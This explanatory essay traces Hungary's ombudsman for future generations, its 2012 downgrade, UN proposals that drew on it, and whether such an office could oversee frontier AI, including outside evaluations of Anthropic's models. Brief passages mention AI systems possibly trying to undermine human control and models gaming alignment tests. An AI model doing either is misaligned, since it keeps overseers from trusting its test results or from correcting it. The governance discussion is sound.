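# What Hungary's ombudsman for future generations teaches about long-term AI governance

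## Hungary's office for future generations and its loss of independence in 2012

The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations was an independent Hungarian official who, from 2008 to 2011, investigated threats to the environment on behalf of people not yet born. The lawyer Sándor Fülöp was the only person to hold the independent post. In January 2012, a new constitution and a new ombudsman law made it a deputy's position in a general human rights office. People who want governments to plan for the far future, and for risks such as those from advanced AI, cite the office as both a model and a warning.

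### An ombudsman for people who cannot complain

An ombudsman is a public official, usually chosen by a parliament, who investigates complaints against public bodies and reports on them but rarely gives binding orders. Hungary borrowed the idea from Sweden as communist rule ended. The last communist parliament wrote the office into the constitution in 1989, according to Lux's *Analysis of the Performance of the Hungarian Ombudsman Related to Children's Rights*. A law followed in 1993, and the first commissioners started work in 1995, one for civil rights in general and others specializing in minorities and data protection.

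Ombudsmen act mostly on complaints, which people who do not yet exist cannot file. László Sólyom, a jurist who presided over Hungary's Constitutional Court from 1990 to 1998, compared future generations to children and people with disabilities, who have guardians to defend rights they cannot defend themselves. He wanted an ombudsman to act as their guardian (Debisso and Szabó, 2021, *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*). He could also cite a 1994 ruling from his time at the court, in which the judges held that the right to a healthy environment forbids the state to lower the existing level of environmental protection unless another right or constitutional principle makes it unavoidable. They also held that the state must provide institutions to guarantee this protection.

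The office's legal adviser, Tóth Ambrusné (2010), gave a more practical justification in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*. She wrote that a specialised ombudsman makes sense where nobody can say exactly whose rights are at stake, or where the victims know so much less than the violator that legal aid would not close the gap. She thought both conditions applied here.

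### The campaign, 2000 to 2008

The campaign for the office began outside government. Védegylet (Protect the Future), a green civic group, called for it in May 2000 with a draft bill by Sólyom. That November, Védegylet and other groups set up a shadow ombudsman, which took up environmental cases under the draft bill's rules and published annual reports. Two MPs, Katalin Szili and Gyula Hegyi, brought the bill to Parliament in 2001. It failed because it needed a two-thirds majority and one large party would not support it. A second attempt passed two committees around the 2006 election, but the parliamentary term ended before a final vote.

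By 2007 the proposal had a better chance. Sólyom was now President of the Republic, a mostly ceremonial post whose holder parties like to stay on good terms with. The leak of a speech in which the prime minister admitted withholding budget information before the election had made politics more hostile, and Tóth Ambrusné believed the parties were glad of something they could agree on. Védegylet won them over one at a time. The Free Democrats, who wanted a cheap state, objected to yet another institution, so the deal abolished the post of deputy to the civil rights commissioner. The main opposition party liked the idea of an official with strong powers to investigate the state. Védegylet called a press conference straight after the parties' round table, which made it hard for anyone to back out.

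About 85 percent of the powers in Védegylet's proposal survived the bargaining, but the subject matter shrank more. Baranyai (2008), a colleague of Tóth Ambrusné's, explained in *Novel institutions relating to sustainable development in Hungary* that the original concept had covered social and children's rights, and the conduct of companies as well as the state. Parliament had instead created "a specific environmental ombudsman with no reference to future generations". He exaggerated a little, because the title and one clause on local development plans do mention future generations.

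Parliament passed the amendment by a nearly unanimous vote, most likely in the last days of November 2007. Tóth Ambrusné and Baranyai both give December, but the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary's *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) gives November, which fits the parliamentary papers better. The text for the final vote, the Hungarian Parliament's *az állampolgári jogok országgyűlési biztosáról szóló 1993. évi LIX. törvény módosításáról* (2007), reached the house on 22 November, with sponsors from all five parties. Under that text, the President would name a candidate within thirty days of the law's promulgation, and a committee was already questioning one by 12 December. The law was probably promulgated in December.

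Filling the post took another five months. The candidate in December was Boldizsár Nagy, a jurist who had helped Sólyom with the 2001 bill. The Hungarian Parliament's human rights committee backed him by 16 votes to none, according to its *állásfoglalása az állampolgári jogok országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról* (2007), but he never won the required two thirds in the full chamber. The committee split over a later nominee, Ágnes Bogdányiné Mészáros, with 10 votes for, 2 against and 7 abstentions, according to its *állásfoglalása a jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról* (2008). In all, three rounds of voting failed. The parties said they objected to Sólyom picking his candidates without consulting them. Parliament finally elected Fülöp on 26 May 2008, for a six-year term.

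### What the Commissioner could do

The Hungarian Parliament's *Act LIX of 1993 on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights (Ombudsman)* (1993), as amended in 2007, set out the Commissioner's powers. They went further than those of the other ombudsmen, and some were much stronger than others.

Anyone could complain to the Commissioner free of charge after exhausting the available administrative appeals, and the Commissioner could also open an investigation without a complaint. The Commissioner generally could not investigate a case that was pending in court or had been decided by a final judgment. Each investigation ended in a statement, often with recommendations. Recipients had to respond to the substance of the recommendations within thirty days but did not have to follow them.

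*Obtaining information.* The Commissioner could question anyone, including private companies, about matters affecting the environment. He could read files protected by business or state secrecy. If he could not get the facts another way, he could enter land where some activity threatened irreversible damage. When somebody refused, he could go to the Municipal Court of Budapest, which had to decide within eight days, and nobody could appeal its order.

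*Commenting on bills and plans.* The Commissioner had to give an opinion on draft laws in his field and could propose laws himself. He could also comment on municipalities' long-term plans and was supposed to help prepare Hungary's positions in the European Union. None of this advice was binding. Tóth Ambrusné complained that ministries sometimes sent their drafts late or not at all. Two years in, the government had still not supplied the papers the Commissioner needed for the EU work.

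The Commissioner could call on a polluter to stop and to repair the damage. The polluter had thirty days to answer, or five if the Commissioner said the matter was urgent. If the answer did not satisfy the Commissioner, he could ask a court to forbid the activity.

If an authority ordered a decision to be carried out immediately while it could still be appealed, the Commissioner could ask the authority to suspend the order if he thought the decision was illegal and the damage would be irreparable. If a decision was final and no court had reviewed it, he could require the supervising body to review it and decide within thirty days. If that body disagreed with him, he could take the matter to court.

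The ombudsman could intervene in other people's lawsuits over environmental decisions. If a public owner failed to claim damages from a polluter within sixty days of his request, he could bring the claim himself for the benefit of the state budget. He could also petition the Constitutional Court directly to review a law.

The Commissioner could compel a reply, a review and, with a court's help, access to information, but he could not stop a factory or cancel a permit. Descriptions of the office are often unclear about this limit. Even the Commissioner's annual report lists "suspending the execution of administrative resolutions" among his measures, although the Act only allowed him to ask for a suspension. In the preface, however, Fülöp wrote that his statements "are not binding".

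### The office at work

Fülöp's office was fully running by the end of 2008. It had 35 staff according to Fülöp and Tóth Ambrusné, or about 40 according to a poster from the research project Converge. The smaller figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the office itself. Nineteen of the 35 were lawyers, and the rest included two biologists, two economists and a doctor. Parliament gave the office 266.8 million forints for 2009 and slightly less for 2010.

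From the second half of 2008 to the end of 2009, the office received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished 97. Thirty-seven of those ended in a statement, and 26 of the statements found something improper. Tóth Ambrusné admitted to a substantial backlog and blamed it on the work of building an office from nothing. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp spoke of about 200 "substantial" cases a year. That is close to the earlier rate of about 180 investigations a year and well below the rate of complaints, so he was probably counting investigations.

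The office rarely used its stronger powers in this first period. It joined three administrative lawsuits and one civil lawsuit, started one legal action of its own and sent one petition to the Constitutional Court. Most of its legislative work was routine consultation, on 81 proposals.

A complaint about a power plant in the town of Szerencs led to Fülöp's office helping to draft a national law. The authorities had licensed the plant in the buffer zone of a World Heritage site known for its wine-growing landscape, and a civic group complained. Fülöp's staff found that growing energy grass would endanger the vineyards and that nobody had assessed the plant's effect on the site before licensing it. They also had doubts about its energy efficiency and the traffic. The supervising authority rejected Fülöp's recommendations, and a court sided with the authority. But the investigation also found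 that Hungary had never properly implemented the World Heritage Convention, and Fülöp recommended a law to do so. The culture ministry agreed and included his office in the drafting. By the office's own account, much of what it proposed went into the bill.

Other complaints ended better for the complainants. In Mohács, two neighbours of a fibreboard factory complained about noise, and Fülöp found that the environmental inspectorate should have demanded a plan to reduce it. The authorities then measured the noise and decided to act. Tóth Ambrusné counted this as a direct success, though she did not report whether the factory became quieter.

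### The downgrade

The law made the Commissioner hard to remove. Parliament could end his term early only by a two-thirds vote and on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction or more than ninety days' neglect of his duties. He hired and dismissed his own staff, and the ombudsmen had their own chapter in the state budget. These rules did not stop a large enough majority from rewriting the law.

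In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and its Christian Democrat allies won more than two thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution without any other party's votes. Both parties had sponsored the 2007 bill. A year later they adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. Under it, a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights (here also "the chief ombudsman") would replace the separate commissioners and have deputies for minorities and for future generations.

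Fülöp said in the 2016 interview that there had been an attempt to "totally eradicate the Office", and that support from hundreds of NGOs, from religious organisations and from some political forces saved a deputy's post. He did not say who made the attempt or how close it came to succeeding. He was speaking about his own job five years later, so this is a well-placed witness's account rather than established fact.

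The Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011 on the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (2011), promulgated that July and in force from 1 January 2012, set out the details. The general ombudsman kept his post under a new title. Fülöp became a deputy on the day the law took effect, without resigning or facing a vote, and his term would now end whenever the general ombudsman's did. Parliament had elected the general ombudsman for six years in September 2007, so Fülöp's term would end in September 2013 at the latest, instead of May 2014.

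Lux notes that the official case for a merger had some support, since many European countries already had a single ombudsman's office and the change promised lower costs and more transparency. In hindsight, she counts it as part of the government's drive to centralise power. The same reform replaced the data protection commissioner with a new authority, and in 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had removed him unlawfully.

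The two posts compare as follows.

| | Commissioner, 2008 to 2011 | Deputy for Future Generations, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| How chosen | The President nominates; Parliament elects by two thirds | The chief ombudsman nominates; Parliament elects by two thirds |
| Term | Six years, renewable once | Six years, renewable once |
| Own powers | Investigates, demands information, comments on bills, goes to court | Monitors, warns, proposes inquiries and takes part in the chief's; since December 2013 may also propose laws |
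| Staff | 35, whom the Commissioner hires and dismisses | Works in the chief's office, whose rules fix the number of posts; since 2021 the deputy hires and dismisses the staff in them |
| Route to the Constitutional Court | Direct | Only by a proposal to the chief |
| If deputy and chief disagree | Does not arise: the general ombudsman had to stay out of the Commissioner's field | The chief decides, but must explain a refusal in the annual report to Parliament |

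The deputy may not have had a formal right to warn the public at first. Under the government's draft of the law, the equivalent deputy for minorities was to report dangers only to the chief ombudsman. The current wording, which requires both deputies to inform "the institutions concerned and the public" as well, dates from December 2013.

Some of the old powers passed to the chief ombudsman, who can comment on bills and long-term plans and intervene in court reviews of environmental decisions. But the Hungarian Parliament's 2011 Act contains no equivalent of the rights to ask a court to forbid a polluter's activity or to sue for damages that a public owner has failed to claim. When someone refuses to hand over information, the chief ombudsman can no longer get a court order within eight days and instead names the offender in a report.

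Debisso and Marcel Szabó, who was himself the second holder of the post, see the new arrangement more favourably. The Fundamental Law obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources and cultural treasures for future generations, which the old constitution did not do in such terms. They argue that the deputy's mandate therefore extends beyond the environment to anything that affects those generations, even state debt. They call the deputy "procedurally autonomous" but concede that only the chief ombudsman can carry out an investigation. The new arrangement therefore covered more subjects but gave the deputy fewer means of acting alone.

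Fülöp stayed for eight months under the new rules and left in August 2012. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, by the ombudsman's office (AJBH), attributes his resignation to the merger. Fülöp has nonetheless described the deputy's work as a continuation of his own. Parliament elected Szabó in October 2012, and in December 2013 it allowed the deputy to use the title "Ombudsman for Future Generations".

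## The case for copying the office, from Hungary to the United Nations

People who want other governments to copy the Hungarian office usually start from elections. A politician who asks for sacrifices now for a benefit that arrives in forty years has to answer to today's voters, and most of the people who gain cannot vote. The UN's World Commission on Environment and Development wrote in 1987, "We act as we do because we can get away with it." Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, repeated the line in the United Nations' *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013). In its brochure on ombudspersons for future generations, the World Future Council, a campaign group founded in 2007, also blamed governments for treating economic growth as the measure of welfare, although above a certain income people's wellbeing may depend more on health, social contact or free time.

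The bias also affects official calculations. When economists compare a policy's cost today with the damage it would prevent later, they reduce the value of that damage by a discount rate, a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1.4 percent a year, a loss of one million forints a century from now counts as about 249,000 forints today. At 5.5 percent, it counts as about 4,700. Ban used these two rates as his example and saw a solid case for lower rates, though economists still disagree about the right figure. The people who will bear the loss cannot object to the choice of rate, complain to an authority or sue. An official with the right to comment on draft laws and plans could at least object for them.

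Debisso and Szabó supply evidence that such an official can get results. Their best example began in 2017, when Parliament debated an amendment that put the economic uses of forests ahead of conservation. The Deputy for Future Generations told several committees that the amendment was unconstitutional, but Parliament passed it. He then asked the chief ombudsman to petition the Constitutional Court, which found several parts of the amendment unconstitutional in July 2020. In an earlier case, in 2015, the court struck down clauses that would have let other state authorities take over conservation areas from the national parks, and it cited the deputy's statement.

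Some of their other examples are weaker. In 2013 the deputy warned that a planned mobile flood barrier in Budapest would destroy riverside forest, but Debisso and Szabó do not report whether the city changed its plans. They are also insiders. Szabó was the deputy whose statement the court cited in 2015, and he was a judge on that court when the article appeared. The rulings are on record, but the account of how much the deputy contributed to them is partly Szabó's assessment of his own work.

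All of these cases date from after the downgrade, so they support copying the deputy's post more than the independent Commissioner's. Debisso and Szabó recommend copying the deputy's post because many countries already have an ombudsman, and they think adding future generations to that official's duties is more realistic than creating a new body while governments are cutting bureaucracy. They also report that the chief ombudsman had never rejected an investigation that the deputy initiated. The campaigners who took the idea to the UN wanted something closer to the original independent Commissioner.

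### Malta's guardian and the Rio+20 campaign

The idea had originally come to Hungary from the UN. During preparations for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, when Hungary had no ombudsmen yet, Malta proposed a guardian for future generations who would "alert the international community of threats" to their wellbeing. Malta later explained that the world had no institution to entrust with its "collective concern for our common heritage". When Sólyom made the case for a Hungarian ombudsman for future generations in 2000, he remarked that "guardian", the word used in international law, fitted the job well.

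Governments did not create Malta's proposed guardian, but campaigners tried again before Rio+20, the UN summit on sustainable development in June 2012. The summit's official group for children and youth and a coalition called the Alliance for Future Generations led a campaign for a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations. They cited the existing High Commissioners for refugees and for human rights as inspiration. The youth group also wanted every country to have an ombudsperson who would assess the long-term effects of laws, answer citizens' petitions, investigate environmental offences and go to court if conciliation failed. These duties were almost the same as Fülöp's, although Ban did not mention Hungary when he summarised the proposal.

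By the time governments met in Rio, Hungary had already given up its independent Commissioner, and Fülöp resigned two months after the summit. The summit did not agree to a High Commissioner, but invited the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to write a report. In September the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, or FDSD (2012), joined other groups in urging him to give the report priority and proper resources.

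### Hungary as one of eight models

Ban's August 2013 report described Hungary's office at more length than the later UN proposals do. He reviewed institutions in Canada, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Israel, New Zealand, Norway and Wales. He described how Hungary's Commissioner investigated complaints, obtained information, entered property and argued for sustainable policies, but left out the Commissioner's power to go to court. He noted that a "single, broader entity" had replaced the office in 2012 but did not say whether anything had been lost.

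Ban carried very little of this over to the UN. The High Commissioner in his list of options would speak up for future generations, do research and advise governments that asked. The office would have no staff in the field, and governments could choose whether to report to it. Ban wrote that even its proponents accepted that the powers of national institutions "would largely be absent at the international level". He also listed three other options: a special envoy, which would be cheaper, a regular item on the agenda of the UN's sustainable development forum, and better coordination among UN agencies. Ten years later his successor, António Guterres, acknowledged that only the coordination had made any progress.

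Hungary's ombudsman's office tried to keep the proposal for a High Commissioner from being dropped. In April 2014 it brought most of the eight institutions together with academics and campaigners in the Hungarian Parliament building, at a conference that Szabó helped to organise, according to D&T's *Model Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2014). The participants adopted AJBH's *Budapest Memorandum* (2014), which backed "the UN Secretary-General's proposal to establish a High Commissioner", although Ban had only listed the post as one of four options. The meeting also led to the Network of Institutions for Future Generations, where such offices share their experience. Debisso and Szabó count 44 institutions behind the memorandum, but the published text names 26 individuals and nine partner organisations, including the World Future Council. Szabó signed in a personal capacity.

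A decade later, the office of Hungary's deputy ombudsman for future generations was promoting a less demanding idea that required no new office. At a regional conference in December 2024, it and other ombudsman institutions agreed on the *Budapest Declaration*, which states that ordinary ombudsmen can protect future generations even without an express legal mandate.

### The Special Envoy

Guterres revived the UN proposal in 2021. In *Our Common Agenda*, his United Nations reform programme, he noted that some countries had committees for the future or commissioners who "advise governments and public bodies". He did not name Hungary in that passage, and he mentioned only advice, the least distinctive thing its Commissioner had done. He proposed four things:

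- a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would represent people born over the coming century;
- a Futures Laboratory, to help the UN and governments with forecasting, impact assessments and preparation for catastrophic risks;
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that had supervised former colonies and had been idle since 1994;
- a declaration on duties to future generations.

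A UN ombudsperson appeared in the text too, as one of several ideas whose viability the envoy might help to explore.

By the time the United Nations published *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), governments had rejected the plan for the Trusteeship Council. Guterres now suggested a commission under the General Assembly, where countries could debate and compare practice but not make decisions. The envoy "would not be operational" and would only advise and advocate. Hungary reappears in the endnotes, one of which credits its Ombudsman for Future Generations with "a number of special powers" under the current constitution and ombudsman law. That note does not mention that the most important of those powers belong to the chief ombudsman, or that the office had once been independent.

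World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at a summit in New York that September. They promised to "implement, institutionalize and monitor" its commitments in national, regional and global policymaking, and to carry out "the institutional reforms necessary to ensure evidence-based decision-making". They also pledged to "harness the benefits of existing, new and emerging technologies and mitigate the associated risks" through good governance at every level. The declaration doesn't oblige countries to create an ombudsman or any other particular body, and it names neither Hungary nor any other national model. Guterres's commission was reduced to a single high-level meeting of the General Assembly. Governments only "take note of the Secretary-General's proposal" for an envoy, which in UN language commits them to nothing.

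On 7 October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's policy chief, announced that Guterres would go ahead with an envoy. The World Federalist Movement's *One big step closer to a UN special envoy on future generations* called this a "huge boost", and in November the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) discussed candidates. But in June 2025, when money was short, the budget committee of member states declined to fund the post. UN officials finished the envoy's terms of reference anyway, and they describe the appointment as "temporarily on hold" on the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* page, which tracks this part of the Declaration.

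*Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) found the post still empty in August 2026, and there has been no sign of an appointment since. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so the decision will probably fall to his successor. Supporters have tried to use the budget crisis as an argument for the post. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, published by SOIF, a group that promotes long-term planning, says a private donor could pay for it. The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that an envoy could push the UN's cost-cutting reforms beyond short-term fixes.

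Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar who has chaired the network, thinks the less visible work may matter as much. The UN planned a group of contact people for future generations across its agencies, and Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a coalition of governments that press for the Declaration's promises to be kept. The General Assembly will review progress during its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and Tilbury expects the meeting at the start of the session.

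### How much of the Hungarian office survives

The table shows which of the Commissioner's four main powers each proposal includes.

| Proposal | Takes complaints | Investigates | Can demand information | Can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Commissioner, 2008 to 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a court order if necessary | Yes |
| National ombudspersons, Rio+20 youth group | Yes | Yes, environmental offences | Not specified | Yes |
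| UN High Commissioner, 2013 | No | No, does research | No, governments report voluntarily | No |
| UN Special Envoy, 2013 | No | No | No | No |
| UN Special Envoy, 2021 | No | No | No | No |
| UN Special Envoy, 2023 | No | No, advises on likely impacts | No | No |
| Declaration, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| EU strategy, 2026, as Tilbury describes it | No | No, the Commission assesses its own proposals | No | No |

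The powers disappear between the second row and the third, where the proposals move from countries to the UN. This is partly because a UN official has no court like the one in Budapest, which could order a ministry to open its files. Politics probably matters more. In 2007 Hungary's main opposition party liked the idea of an official who would investigate the government. The UN has no such opposition, and a High Commissioner with Fülöp's powers would have investigated the same member governments that voted on the post.

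The EU has moved faster than the UN, with a similar result. Védegylet, the group behind the Hungarian campaign, had called for a European Ombudsman for Future Generations. On 4 March 2026 the European Commission instead adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, under Glenn Micallef, the commissioner responsible for youth and intergenerational fairness. The Commission promised to use forecasting more, to add a check on how major proposals affect young people to its lawmaking rules, and to publish an index of fairness between generations. It will report on progress in early 2028. Tilbury praises the EU for having a strategy and a responsible politician within eighteen months of a UN declaration. But Micallef belongs to the Commission, whose proposals an ombudsman would want to check, and Tilbury's account mentions no new place for citizens to complain.

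### By what right?

The main objection to all these offices is democratic. Voters can choose and remove an MP, but people who do not yet exist cannot appoint, instruct or dismiss anyone, so an official who claims to speak for them may only be lending extra authority to his own opinions. Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati (2023), in *Representing the Absent*, ask who can claim to be a "legitimate guardian of past or future generations", and on what criteria. Ban granted in 2013 that nobody can know what future people will want, but answered that they will certainly need some basic things, such as health, subsistence and peace. That is a much stronger argument for an official who guards against irreversible damage than for one with views on, say, pensions.

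It is also hard to say who the official represents. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change which people are born. Those who grow up under a bad energy policy, for example, might never have existed under a better one, so it is unclear in what sense the policy has harmed them. One reply, which Ban's report also gives, is that we can have duties even when no particular person holds the matching right. Hungarian law has not settled the question. The Fundamental Law protects the "interests" of future generations, while the ombudsman law refers to their "rights".

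Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, conclude that an ombudsman can meet the democratic objection. An ombudsman cannot punish anyone or force anyone to act, so elected politicians keep the power to decide. They argue that this makes the office compatible with several ideas of democratic legitimacy and easier for parliaments to accept. Drawing on ombudsmen in other fields, they add that such an office can still sometimes make a political difference. A defence published by FDSD goes further, drawing on the political philosopher Pierre Rosanvallon to argue that democracy needs an office of this kind to correct its short-termism.

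Beckman and Uggla's argument fits the deputy better than it fits the Commissioner of 2008. Fülöp could force an authority to review a final decision and could ask a court to make a company hand over information. Somebody else made the ruling in each case, and Parliament, which had elected him by a two-thirds majority, could change the law, so the objection does not defeat the case for the stronger office. But a company loses money while it waits for officials to re-examine its permit, and saying that the Commissioner only advises does not address that loss. The precautionary argument is a better answer, because a company can make up for a delay later, while a destroyed habitat often can't be restored.

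The UN's envoy would easily pass the democratic test because it would have almost no power to abuse. Green House, a British think tank, went further and took the Hungarian ombudsman as a precedent for formally representing future people in parliament. If those representatives had votes or a veto, they would be making decisions, and Beckman and Uggla's defence would no longer apply to them.

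## Would such an office help with catastrophic and AI risk?

The Hungarian office and the UN proposals came out of environmental politics, but researchers who study catastrophic risk took up the idea for different reasons. Many of them are longtermists, who think that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* argues that future people have an enormous stake in what governments do now but nobody to represent them. A plague that ended civilisation, for example, would kill the people alive and also prevent trillions of future lives.

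### Hungary in the longtermist proposals

In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024, first published in 2018), Jones, O'Brien and Ryan compared institutions in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales to draw lessons for Britain. They concluded that any such institution should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from new technologies, including AI, synthetic biology and geoengineering. By existential risks they meant those that could end human civilisation or the human species. Hungary's Commissioner had no such mandate. Israel's commission (2001 to 2006) came closest, because the notes to its founding law mentioned harm from genetic engineering and other technologies.

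Jones and colleagues called the Hungarian office one of the strongest of its kind but advised Britain against copying its powers, at least at first. They argued that politicians tend to reject institutions that get too much power too early. They preferred an informal group of MPs from all parties, which formed in October 2017, and a duty to describe the long-term risks of every government bill. Later, a joint committee of both houses could check bills. They admitted that the bodies politicians will tolerate may be too weak to protect future generations.

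They also wrote that the Hungarian office brought more than 200 legal cases a year, but those were almost certainly investigations rather than court cases.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill (2021) took their lesson about Hungary from Jones and colleagues. They mention Hungary once, alongside Israel, as evidence that offices with a veto or "other similarly decisive powers" are still too partisan to survive an election cycle. Hungary is a poor example of decisive power because its ombudsman could not even suspend a permit, whereas Israel's commissioner could in effect block bills.

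For now, John and MacAskill recommend three reforms that a new government would have less reason to repeal. Research institutes inside government would publish reports on long-term trends. Legislators would have to assess a bill's effects on posterity, perhaps with an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A permanent assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise on behalf of future generations. Over the coming decades and centuries, they would like parliaments to add a chamber that would act for future people and could block laws. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

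The closest match to the Hungarian office is one of 33 possible reforms listed in John's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019), an ombudsperson who takes and investigates complaints and can go to court but cannot impose penalties. John does not name Hungary in describing this role. He credits Marcel Szabó, the second deputy, only with a separate proposal for a 1 percent import tax on world trade to pay for projects that benefit the future. One commenter worried that politicians would capture the stronger institutions on the list, since they can defend almost any policy in the name of future generations, including both halting the use of a resource and using it up faster.

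These works either cite Hungary as a warning or use it as a template without naming it. None proposes giving the Commissioner's powers to an AI watchdog.

### An invented case: an AI model on the power grid

Suppose a country gave an official the powers Hungary's Commissioner had in 2008 and extended the mandate from the environment to catastrophic risks from technology, as Jones and colleagues want. The country's energy authority then allows the electricity grid operator to hand control of the grid to an American company's frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Millions of people could lose power if the model malfunctioned or someone hijacked it. After a few years, the operator might also have no staff left who could run the grid without the model.

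In Hungary, a case often began with someone who lived nearby, such as the neighbours in Mohács who could hear the fibreboard factory. By contrast, the people most likely to notice a flaw in an AI model work for the developer or the grid company. An engineer there might complain, but only after exhausting the available administrative appeals. The Commissioner could also open an investigation without a complaint, but then the office's own staff would have to know where to look.

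The official could question the authority and the grid company and read their files, including business secrets. If either refused, a court would have to decide within eight days, and nobody could appeal its order. The developer's safety tests would be harder to get, because they are probably on servers in the United States, where the order might have no force. But the authority can withhold the permit until the developer hands them over. The official could recommend that it do so, and the authority would have to reply within thirty days.

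If the change required a new law, the official would comment on the draft. The government could ignore the comments, or send the draft too late, as Hungarian ministries sometimes did.

*Stopping the handover.* If the authority let the handover go ahead while appeals were still open, the official could ask for a suspension by arguing that the decision was illegal and the damage would be irreparable. Illegality would be hard to show. In Mohács, the authorities could measure the factory's noise and decide whether it was too loud, but if no law sets a safety standard for models that run a grid, the authority may have broken no rule by approving one. The lack of a standard would also weaken the official's case in a lawsuit over the final permit, or in a request that a court forbid the activity.

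Parliament could pass a safety standard, but experts do not yet know what it should contain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but she adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game those tests.

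The official could also ask the Constitutional Court to review a law that allowed the handover. The Hungarian court's 1994 rule against lowering environmental protection helps where strong protection already exists, but there may be very little existing protection against AI risks.

The Commissioner's powers allowed fairly quick action. In an urgent case, the official would wait eight days for the order on information and five for the company's answer, and could then ask a court for a ban about two weeks after the first refusal. The workload would probably cause longer delays, since Fülöp's office soon had a substantial backlog. Even a quick ban would cover only this one grid. Other customers could keep using the model, and the developer could keep training its successor abroad.

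### What a right to information would add

In October 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, said it had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. No law required Anthropic to grant such unusual access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some safety evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators would see it and publish their conclusions.

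If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to check the results properly. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025 and that METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times.

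The public got these conclusions without most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

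Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows what readers of a public version can miss. The public version acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which put the central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in July, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

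The Hungarian Commissioner's right to information would have added little to what METR could read at Anthropic in October, but it would have mattered more for evaluators with worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed another part of the August report for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. A legal right would also cover developers who prefer not to invite anyone. Companies have promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators, but an evaluator whom a company turns away needs a right that a court will enforce.

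The public might still see no more than it does now. Officials who are allowed to read trade secrets usually can't publish them, and Anthropic had a serious reason for its redactions, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could speed it up for everyone. But a statute could let a court or the official, rather than the company, decide what to keep secret. The official could also brief ministers or a parliamentary committee in private. The evidence might not settle the matter for them either, since METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

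### An ombudsman or an AI regulator?

A specialist regulator could fill most of the gaps in the grid example. It could write the missing safety standard, hire people who know how to test models, and refuse a permit without first persuading another authority. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gave the European Commission similar powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine developers who refuse. The Act also covers foreign developers who offer their models in the EU.

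Fülöp's office would have struggled to do such work because most of its staff were lawyers. It could call in outside experts, but an AI regulator needs staff who can check a developer's tests every week.

An ombudsman is good at finding regulators' weaknesses. A government that hopes for investment may press its regulator to approve a model quickly. A regulator may also come to depend on the few companies it oversees, because they know the most about their own models. In Mohács, the authorities acted on the factory's noise only after Fülöp's office pointed out the inspectorate's failure.

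An ombudsman could do the same for AI. If a worker at an AI developer warned the regulator and heard nothing, they could complain to the ombudsman, who could read the regulator's file and demand an answer. That takes much less technical knowledge than testing a model. But the ombudsman needs a regulator with the power to act, so a country with neither institution would do better to set up the regulator first.

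### Does anyone need to speak for the unborn?

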